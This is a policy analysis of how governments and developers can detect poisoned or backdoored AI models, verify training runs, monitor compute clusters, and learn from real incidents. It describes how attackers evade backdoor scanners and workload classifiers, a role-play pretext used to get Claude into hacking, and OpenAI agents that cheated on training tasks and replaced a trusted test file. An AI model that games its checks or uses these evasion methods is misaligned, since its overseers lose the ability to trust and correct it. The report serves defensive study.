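Investigators can detect tampering better if they can compare a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models poisoned to insert a word or sentence whenever they performed a certain task, such as writing verse. Their method first finds the tasks on which the two versions differ most, then looks for wording that recurs only in the fine-tuned version. It correctly identified the affected task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. In most of the rest, the attack had failed, and the model rarely produced the planted wording. Among the 53 models where the attack succeeded, the method identified the task in 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

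When few models are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If 10 out of 1,000 models were poisoned, an auditor with these rates would flag about five of them along with 33 clean ones. Officials supervising 15 large developers could investigate every alarm, but this would be harder for a platform that hosts thousands of models.

The comparison also requires a good list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from their list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. The comparison also requires a clean original model. If the poison had entered during pretraining, both versions might show the same behaviour, and the comparison would not detect the poison.

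### Access to weights and training data

Investigators who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers and watch its internal activity. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that corrupted them, and Microsoft's scanner uses this. It gets the model to repeat fragments of these examples, then checks which fragments attract an unusual amount of the model's attention or make its answers unusually predictable. Investigators do not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

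According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a true false-alarm rate as high as 20 per cent could plausibly have produced the same result. The models had at most 14 billion weights. When the planted behaviour was more varied, such as writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

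Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's response to each of about 50,000 tokens and compared these changes with those in several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the most suspicious token was part of the real trigger. A related test for whether a backdoor existed wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after Khilar corrected for differences in how the models had been trained.

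The method failed against some attackers who knew how it worked. The test reads early layers of the model, and when attackers left those layers unchanged, Khilar still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. But Khilar found no triggers in 16 models whose attacker had left a larger block of layers untrained and then disguised it with unrelated changes, such as random noise. Another attacker trained the model to pass the test, which hid the trigger while the backdoor kept working perfectly. The experiments used small models, and the method requires a trusted original version of the model.

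Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. These proofs do not cover an outsider who can only poison the data, but they are more relevant to an insider who can write to the weights. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence against tampering by an insider than against poisoning by a malicious website.

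Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. Prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked higher than chance for all eight backdoors they tested, and an attacker who knew the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it does not give a rate of detection or false alarms. Internal activity can also expose a backdoor as it operates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that separated sleeper agents about to misbehave from normally behaving ones almost perfectly, though this requires someone to be monitoring the model when the trigger appears.

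Access to the training data helps when the poison is visible. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several datasets. When 12.5 per cent of a dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at about 3 per cent, one of three. A sample of 100 from the dataset with 12.5 per cent poisoning would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the model probably missed more than half. One correct warning could still be enough to start an investigation.

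Draganov and colleagues show how an attacker could avoid such monitoring. Even with a full description of their attack, including the favoured subject and examples, one AI filter caught fewer than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Paraphrasing every answer weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. In all, the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data. Questioning the finished models exposed the simple version of the attack more often, but was much less effective when a trigger controlled the sentiment.

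| Investigators' access | Best result | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A trigger in about 2% of tries; no secret loyalties without knowing whom they favoured | 0.17% of tries | Investigators must guess what to look for |
| Outputs before and after fine-tuning | 45 of 53 successful attacks | 1 of 30 clean models | Misses poison already in the original model |
| Weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models | Varied behaviour and attackers who know the test |
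| Training data | 5 of the 7 most suspicious conversations were poisoned | 2 of the same 7 | Poison that looks harmless |

These experiments measured different attacks, so their rates cannot be strictly ranked against each other. They do support the premise that both outsiders and the developer can miss tampering. A developer has a large advantage over an outside tester because it has the weights, the data and earlier versions of the model, but this helps only if it uses them to look for tampering.

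### Records that could show training was clean

A developer can also narrow down how tampering could have happened by keeping provenance records, which show where each part of the data came from, who supplied it and how the developer filtered it. If a supplier later turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the records to find the affected models. But accurate records don't make the data safe, because a web page can be poisoned even if its recorded address and date are correct.

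Access logs show which employees or programs changed the data, code or weights, so they are most useful against insiders. A company can send copies of the logs to a separate system run by different administrators, which makes it harder for an insider to rewrite the copies.

A company can take cryptographic fingerprints of its datasets and of its checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. If it deposits a dataset's fingerprint with an outside body in March, an investigator can check in June whether the file has changed, and the outside body learns nothing about the contents. However, if the dataset was already poisoned in March, the fingerprint will still match. Fingerprints of successive checkpoints also do not show that the declared data caused the changes between them.

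### Checking a training run step by step

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to test whether a company really trained a model on the data it declares. The method works as follows:

1. **Commit to the data.** Before training, the company computes a fingerprint of every item in the dataset, joins the fingerprints together with a random number, and computes a fingerprint of the result. This final number, the seed, determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing a single item would produce a completely different order, so the company can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same training run.
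2. **Save checkpoints.** The company trains the model in the required order and regularly saves its weights, as most developers already do.
3. **Hand over the transcript.** The company gives an inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The inspector recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data are correct.
4. **Look for jumps.** The inspector measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large movement may mean that the company used undeclared data or joined two different training runs together.
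5. **Test what the model remembers.** A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. The inspector takes its average error on text withheld from training and subtracts its error on a training item. For an honest run, this difference should usually peak at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that item. The inspector can test a sample of 1 per cent of the data.
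6. **Repeat parts of the training.** The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips introduce slight variations. The inspector therefore divides the gap between the two results by the average distance the weights moved, and investigates if the answer exceeds an agreed limit.

The first five steps would take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, an inspector with 1,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 38 days for these steps. Repeating parts of the training would take extra time and require similar hardware.

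Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested the method mainly on a model with 124 million weights. It detected invented checkpoints, separate training runs joined together, and skipped data. It also detected added data when they made one section of training 50 per cent longer with similar text, or 5 per cent longer with computer code. They acknowledged that smaller additions in a few sections could escape detection.

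The inspector's chance of catching tampering depends on which sections they repeat. Suppose a run has 100 sections and the inspector repeats five at random. If the company secretly changed half of them, the inspector has a 97 per cent chance of repeating at least one changed section, but if it changed only one, the chance is 5 per cent. A change that causes a suspicious jump in the weights would be easier to find.

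Choi and colleagues say the method can't detect small additions that plant a backdoor, or small direct edits to the weights. The method tests whether a company has lied about its data, so a company that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned web documents would declare them truthfully and pass. The full method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, so a complete check of a modern model would also need other methods.

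The inspector must also receive the training data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The developer might then let the inspector take away only fingerprints.

### Reports that could reveal tampering

A developer whose model has an undiscovered backdoor could truthfully answer the 2023 order's question about training integrity the same way as a developer with a clean model. Both could describe careful approvals, secure logs and regular scans, which would show only that they have a security policy.

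Officials would learn more from test results. In the mock attacks that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, testers could secretly add harmless marked examples to a dataset, or try to change a checkpoint, and record whether staff noticed. If staff caught nine out of ten such changes, officials would have a measure of how well the protection works, but they would still not have proof that nobody had made a real change.

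Reports of scans need similar detail. "We found no backdoors" means little unless the company also says which methods it used, what the investigators could access, and how often the same methods found backdoors planted on purpose. Officials should give less weight to a scan if the people who ran it could also have altered the model.

Event reports could reveal actual tampering if they covered fingerprints that no longer match, unapproved changes to the weights, and poisoned examples in a supplier's data. Reports of poisoned data would be especially useful to other developers that buy from the same supplier or collect the same web pages. Under California's narrow definition of an incident, a developer that found a dormant backdoor in time would usually not have to report it. A wider definition would require a report.

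To find tampering that the developer has missed or wants to hide, officials would need independent investigators with access to the weights, data and logs. The experiments suggest that officials will miss most well-hidden behaviour if they can only query the models that companies share under Trump's 2026 order. Investigators could work inside the company and send the government only their findings, which would keep the weights and data out of official files. The company's executives should not be able to choose the investigators on their own, since the backdoor might serve one of them.

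## Measurements of what computing clusters are doing

Officials can learn something about a company's work without seeing its weights or data. A cluster leaves traces in bills, network equipment and electricity meters, and cloud providers already collect many of them for commercial reasons. Officials can often tell from these traces that somebody is training a large model, but it is much harder to tell whether that person is a threat.

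### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A cloud provider knows the name a customer gave, how the customer pays, and the internet addresses the customer logs in from. These details identify the account but don't describe what the customer is computing.

The customer's order also shows the type and number of chips, how the provider connected them and how long the customer used them. An official can use these figures to calculate the most computation the job could have used. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the customer can't have trained a model above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations on those chips alone. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that providers already use such records for billing, planning and detecting fraud. But each provider has records only of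 its own customers, so it wouldn't know if a customer had rented another 1,000 chips elsewhere.

AI chips measure how busy they are, as well as their memory use, temperature and power draw. A provider can read these counters without seeing the customer's data, although the readings may still reveal some trade secrets. Network equipment shows how much data moves between machines, when it moves and where it goes, even if the customer has encrypted it. Chips training one model together must keep exchanging updates, which produces a recognisable pattern of traffic.

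An electricity meter measures the power use of a whole building. In Ansari's example, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A steady load of that size suggests heavy computing, but climate simulations and financial models can also produce such a load. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use alone.

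These records are most useful to a regulator when the company holding them is independent of the company doing the training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that some developers mainly rent their computing, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips supplied by their parent companies. A know-your-customer rule would add little for those two laboratories, because the supplier and the customer belong to the same group. Officials would have to rely on the group's own reports or inspect its data centres.

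### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether chip counters can reveal training that somebody is trying to hide. They relied on a physical difference between training a model and running a finished one, called inference. During inference, a chip works forwards through the model's weights to produce an answer. Training adds a backward step to calculate how each weight should change, which takes twice as many operations as the forward step. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

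Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from Nvidia chips every second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the work. The experiment covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres, with at most eight chips in a machine.

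The researchers collected 1,404 runs. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were idle chips or other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. Then they trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to recognise training.

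The program classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training windows and raised a false alarm on 3.06 per cent of the others. When the researchers withheld all data from one model of chip and tested the program on ordinary jobs running on that chip, it was still at least 99.4 per cent accurate.

Disguised jobs were harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the program to recognise them. The program caught every disguise it had been trained on, but a regulator also has to worry about new ones. It detected an average of 92.2 per cent of jobs that used kinds of disguise kept out of its training. Its lowest detection rates, between 43 and 87 per cent, came when the person hiding the job had studied an earlier version of the program. The hardest jobs to detect were small fine-tuning jobs that change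 only a few of a model's weights. The program detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips at once, because communication between the chips provided more evidence.

This is an advance. Earlier programs had reached about 95 per cent accuracy with customers who weren't hiding anything, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against customers who were. The new experiments were small, though. The runs took about 65 hours in total, averaging less than three minutes each, and used a machine with eight chips, while a large cluster can have 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari think training on larger clusters will remain distinctive because so many chips have to communicate, but they have not tested this.

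Their categories of training also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing attempts. This looks like inference in chip counter readings. The program might still recognise the updates between attempts, but its published accuracy doesn't show how often it would.

The method also depends on genuine readings. A cloud provider controls its own machines and can read the counters directly. A company that owns its cluster could send false readings to a regulator, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need tamper-resistant counters and a secure way to sign what they send. An independent power meter offers a partial check. In 49 of the runs, the researchers also measured electricity at the wall. Some disguises made the computer's main processor do extra work, which showed up in the wall measurements but not in the AI chip's counters.

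### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are secret training runs and the rest are not training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the program would flag 98.9 per cent of the training runs, or about ten, and 3.06 per cent of the other 9,990 jobs, or about 306. An official would then have about 316 jobs to investigate, and 97 per cent of them would not be training runs.

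As with scans for poisoned models, a low error rate is little help when the target is rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent of these jobs correctly, compared with 98.2 per cent for the real program. In the experiment, however, 62 per cent of the runs were training, so most alarms were correct.

| Situation (10,000 jobs, ten of interest) | Jobs flagged | Jobs of interest among them | Share of flags worth investigating |
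|---|---|---|---|
| No other job is training | 316 | 10 | 3% |
| Same, but the ten use the disguise that worked best | 310 | 4 | 1% |
| The ten are among 2,000 training jobs, the rest lawful | 2,223 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Officials check only the 100 largest jobs, which include the ten | 13 | 10 | 78% |

The third row is closest to a commercial provider's situation. Training is legal and common, so even a program that detects it perfectly would flag about 2,000 customers, and officials would need some other reason to suspect the ten. The program is more useful where nobody should be training, such as a site whose owner has declared that it only runs finished models.

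Officials can avoid most false alarms by looking only at very large jobs, as the last row shows. This is sensible if they are searching for an undeclared training run on thousands of chips, but it would miss a hacker using one chip.

The study's error rates apply to 30-second windows, and a one-hour job has 120 of them. If errors were independent and a single alarm were enough to flag a job, the program would flag about 98 per cent of innocent one-hour jobs. A provider would therefore wait for alarms in many windows before flagging a job. That removes random errors, but an unusual scientific job that resembles training in one window may resemble it in all of them. A regulator would need error rates for complete jobs on a provider's real mix of work before using the program to accuse anyone.

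Computing clusters run a broad mix of workloads. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest serves recommendation systems and ordinary cloud customers, and any of these uses could trigger a false alarm.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated each monitoring method by how much development it still needs. A "near term" method needs engineering work but not a scientific breakthrough.

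| Method | What an official could learn | Readiness according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Usable now | Miss privately owned clusters and work at other providers |
| Workload classification | The probable kind of job | Usable now with cooperative customers, near term against disguise | False alarms and untested performance on large clusters |
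| Customer identity checks | Who is renting | Near term | Customers can divide their work between providers |
| Power monitoring | That a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near term using software | Stronger protection against tampering needs research |
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Near term | Older chips may be missing from it |
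| Counting operations inside the chip | How much work each chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Identity checks are technically simple, but getting providers to share information about customers remains an unsolved problem. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a regulatory threshold. This system would still miss a customer who split work among several providers and stayed well below the threshold at each, unless the providers shared their totals.

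A tamper-resistant operation counter would give officials the figure that the thresholds use, but Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. An H100 already counts some of its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and they wouldn't stop an owner from changing the results. For the next several years, regulators will therefore have to rely largely on what companies and cloud providers tell them, supported by inspections.

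Location checks may be available sooner. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A network of several dozen servers could cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It would help officials find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what the chips are computing.

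### Splitting training between small sites

Monitoring large clusters works only if developers need them. Large clusters are very hard to hide because of their power use and physical size, so a developer trying to avoid regulation might divide training among many small sites connected by the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate how well this would work.

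Rahman assumed a much stricter rule than any government has adopted, under which owners must register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The American proposal of 2024 set the threshold at about 100,000 H100s. The developer in the simulation keeps every site at or below the 16-H100 limit, connects the sites at an ordinary home internet speed of 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to about two years.

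The sites lose efficiency in several ways. They train separate copies of the model and combine them only occasionally, so the copies drift apart. They compress their updates to send them over slow connections, which makes the updates less accurate. Each site also has little memory, so the developer may have to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman therefore calculated the size of the run and the number of operations that one well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

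| Size of run after losses from distribution (operations) | Sites | Efficiency compared with a single cluster | Operations a well-designed single-cluster run would need for equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
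| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

At the European threshold, distributing training across sites makes it about three times as expensive, which a well-funded developer could afford. At the American threshold, the developer would spend $3.8 billion and manage more than 4,700 sites to get a model that a good single cluster could produce with about a fifth as many operations. Few organisations could do this, especially without being noticed.

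The low prices assume that a developer can take two years to train, which Rahman allowed because regulation in this scenario has slowed the whole industry. Rahman calculates that at today's pace, a developer should not train for more than about four and a half months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Finishing a run of 10²⁵ operations in that time would take more than five times as much hardware and cost over $150 million.

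The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the training runs done so far. The largest model that Rahman lists as trained in this way over the internet, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. The efficiency estimates come mostly from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Splitting a run of 10²⁴ operations between two sites therefore looks much more certain to work than splitting a run of 10²⁶ among thousands of sites.

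Rahman recommends that owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in 16 H100s. A limit on computing power alone leaves a loophole, because 50 older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can train a much larger model. With the memory limit, a developer using unregistered clusters would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more.

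Ordinary research computers with four or eight chips would stay below both limits. But the rule would reach far more organisations than the 15 companies the Department of Commerce expected to cover in 2024, and most of them would have nothing to do with advanced AI.

Rahman rejects internet monitoring, among other methods, because a site can take part in a hidden network using less than 40 megabits per second of encrypted traffic, which nobody could reliably distinguish from ordinary use. Rahman has more confidence in chip registries, short-notice inspections, financial investigation and rewards for whistleblowers. A hidden network needs many people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it.

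This form of evasion matters more to an international agreement that limits training than to cybersecurity. A government that wanted a secret model might pay for dozens of hidden sites, but a criminal gang has no reason to spend $31 million on training when it can download a finished model or steal access to one.

### Capable models below the threshold

A developer may also stay below a threshold by training efficiently. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including both pretraining and later stages of training. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they were released. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*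 (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The American threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's new models from a leading developer. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

Better methods explain much of the difference. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A government that cut its threshold to a tenth would offset only about two years of progress.

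Developers can also improve a model greatly after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The companies used different data and test settings, so small differences between their models mean little. But an official who knew only the pretraining results would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

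Other methods weaken the link further. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Ansari notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in pretraining, and that too many people do it for regulators to track them all.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 because they relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. The recommendation is more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

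A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may still catch the most dangerous models. Kaplan's statement covered only most Claude models, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded the threshold. A developer can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should give advance notice, but a poor way to decide which finished models are safe. Kaplan's alternative includes testing what models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

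Regulators could also ask what companies use all their computing for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job with its purpose, user, model and chip-hours, and let auditors check the log. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough for their aim of verifying that a company has slowed its research. But if the error is a share of total computing, a company with 100,000 chips could misreport the use of about 6,000 of them, far more than a cyberattack needs.

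### What cluster data shows about cyberattacks

An attacker can do a lot with a trained model and one chip. Suppose a hacker downloads a model with 30 billion weights and has it process 100 million tokens while searching for software flaws and writing exploits. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the job takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at 10 per cent of its theoretical speed would finish in about 17 hours. A 10²⁶-operation training run takes about 17 million times as many operations.

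No register of large clusters or training runs would include this hacker. Workload classification wouldn't help either, because it would correctly identify the job as inference, like millions of lawful jobs. A hacker who used a commercial model through a stolen account wouldn't rent any chips. The useful evidence would then be the developer's record of questions and answers, not the cluster's power draw.

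Cluster data reveals little about tampering. A training run on poisoned data draws the same power and sends the same traffic as a run on clean data. Chip counters also can't distinguish an AI agent testing a practice website from one that has escaped and is attacking a real website, since both are inference. A log of the addresses the agent contacted could.

Network records can also help a developer stop a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing. But someone has to be monitoring the traffic during the transfer, so a quarterly report to the government on the cluster's size would not help.

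Supporters of customer checks can reply that investigators don't need to recognise an attack from the computing it uses. Once a victim finds the internet address an attack came from, investigators can ask the provider who was renting the machine at that address, how the customer paid, and what other machines the same account used. Ansari cites a RAND analysis noting that identity checks, unlike most computing-based methods, don't depend on a size threshold. These checks could therefore identify a hacker who uses only one chip.

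Some evidence suggests that usage records expose abuse. Providers already use them to detect fraud, and commonly suspend accounts that break their rules. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, who used processor counters to detect secret cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines. A provider could use the same approach to warn a customer that an intruder had taken over its account, or to warn a developer that an unapproved job was running on its cluster.

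This evidence is about detecting misuse, which is easier than identifying the person responsible. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could hide by working more slowly, but would earn less. An attacker who needs only 17 hours on one chip loses almost nothing by slowing down. A careful attacker may also use a hacked customer's account, so the records lead first to another victim. Those records can still be useful, because login times and addresses may connect several attacks.

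To find an attacker, investigators need records of small accounts, kept long enough to search after an attack. The know-your-customer proposal of 2024 would have required such records. The other American proposal would have given the government the location and computing power of every large cluster, but that information would rarely help investigators find an attacker.

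## Recorded incidents at AI developers and on rented computing

Account records help investigators only after somebody has noticed an attack. In several publicly known incidents, someone other than the developer noticed the attack first. In others, the developer knew but said nothing publicly until a journalist found out.

### Theft of secrets and models

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the FBI or the public. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the executives had not disclosed it because the hacker took nothing belonging to customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties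 to a foreign government.

An earlier report would have let intelligence agencies check whether the hacker really had no foreign ties and warn other developers, though it would not have recovered the stolen details. This is one of the clearest cases in which officials lacked useful information because a company chose not to share it.

Google lost much more to one of its own engineers. Linwei Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and eventually took more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. Google noticed in December 2023, and the FBI searched Ding's home the next month. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

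Google needed no special rule to involve the FBI, since a company that wants a thief prosecuted has its own reason to call the police. The main delay was in detection, which took Google 19 months. According to prosecutors, Ding avoided attention by pasting the material into a notes program and converting the notes to PDFs. Google could have described its monitoring truthfully in a quarterly report without anyone noticing this weakness, but a mock theft might have exposed it.

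The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but weights have been leaked by people who were allowed to have them. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. It therefore made sense for the 2023 order to require reporting on who possessed a model's weights as well as who owned them.

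Outside partners were also the weak point in an April 2026 incident. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a few members of a private online forum got access to the unreleased Mythos Preview through a system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors. Bloomberg first reported Anthropic's investigation. Using a model without authorization is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off the users.

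Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of about 670 each, so a typical account might not have looked unusual on its own. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts and said it was sharing technical clues with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused. If Anthropic is right, the case supports sharing information between developers.

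### Tampering with training

Nobody has publicly established that an attacker tampered with the training run of a leading model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because planted backdoors have often gone unnoticed in experiments.

The best-known confirmed sabotage took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project and had been dismissed in August. It denied that the sabotage had affected its commercial products or large language models, and called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. ByteDance notified the intern's university and industry associations. The intern had legitimate access, so rules about who may change training code would have been more relevant than defences against outside hackers.

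In May 2025, an insider at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok without altering its training. The company said that an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions had bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because Grok kept bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, but a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have chosen a less obvious change.

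In 2026, OpenAI discovered that the models themselves could threaten training. It said in a technical report published in August that agents had cheated on training tasks, in one case by copying the answer they were supposed to work out. The training process rewarded this cheating, which made later cheating more likely. Agents also replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's testing system with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the replacement.

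These events affected what the models learned, but they differ from the sabotage that the 2023 order was meant to address because no outsider had poisoned the data. A developer describing its protections against "sophisticated threats" would probably have listed spies and disloyal staff, and might not have thought to include the model it was training.

### Attackers using AI or rented computers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a security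 company.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November. Several security researchers complained that the report lacked details that other organisations needed to check their own systems, such as internet addresses used in the attacks. A confidential report to the government could include such details, but potential victims would benefit only if officials passed them on.

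Anthropic detected the attackers by looking at how they used its model, information that a register of large clusters would not have recorded. An earlier government warning might have helped if intelligence agencies already knew the group's methods or the accounts it used.

Developers are not always the first to catch such attackers. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude for about a month to break into Mexican government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of data. The Israeli company Gambit Security had found records of the hacker's conversations with the model. Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

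The same month, Amazon described a larger campaign in which a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, mostly by exploiting weak passwords. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans and tools on a server the attacker had left open to the public. The campaign did not involve Amazon's own cloud, so stricter identity checks there would not have revealed it. The devices' owners could have prevented most of the attacks by turning on two-factor authentication.

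Anthropic's later misuse report suggests such cases are common. WDBO reported that Anthropic found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propaganda groups, among others. Anthropic chose what to count and publish, so the report can't show how often attackers use AI overall.

The strongest case for identity checks on rented servers predates these AI attacks. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software and then entered the networks of several federal agencies. The hackers rented servers in their victims' countries so their traffic looked local. Records of who rented those servers could have given investigators leads after the discovery, but they would have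 been much less useful in the months before it, when nobody had noticed the hackers.

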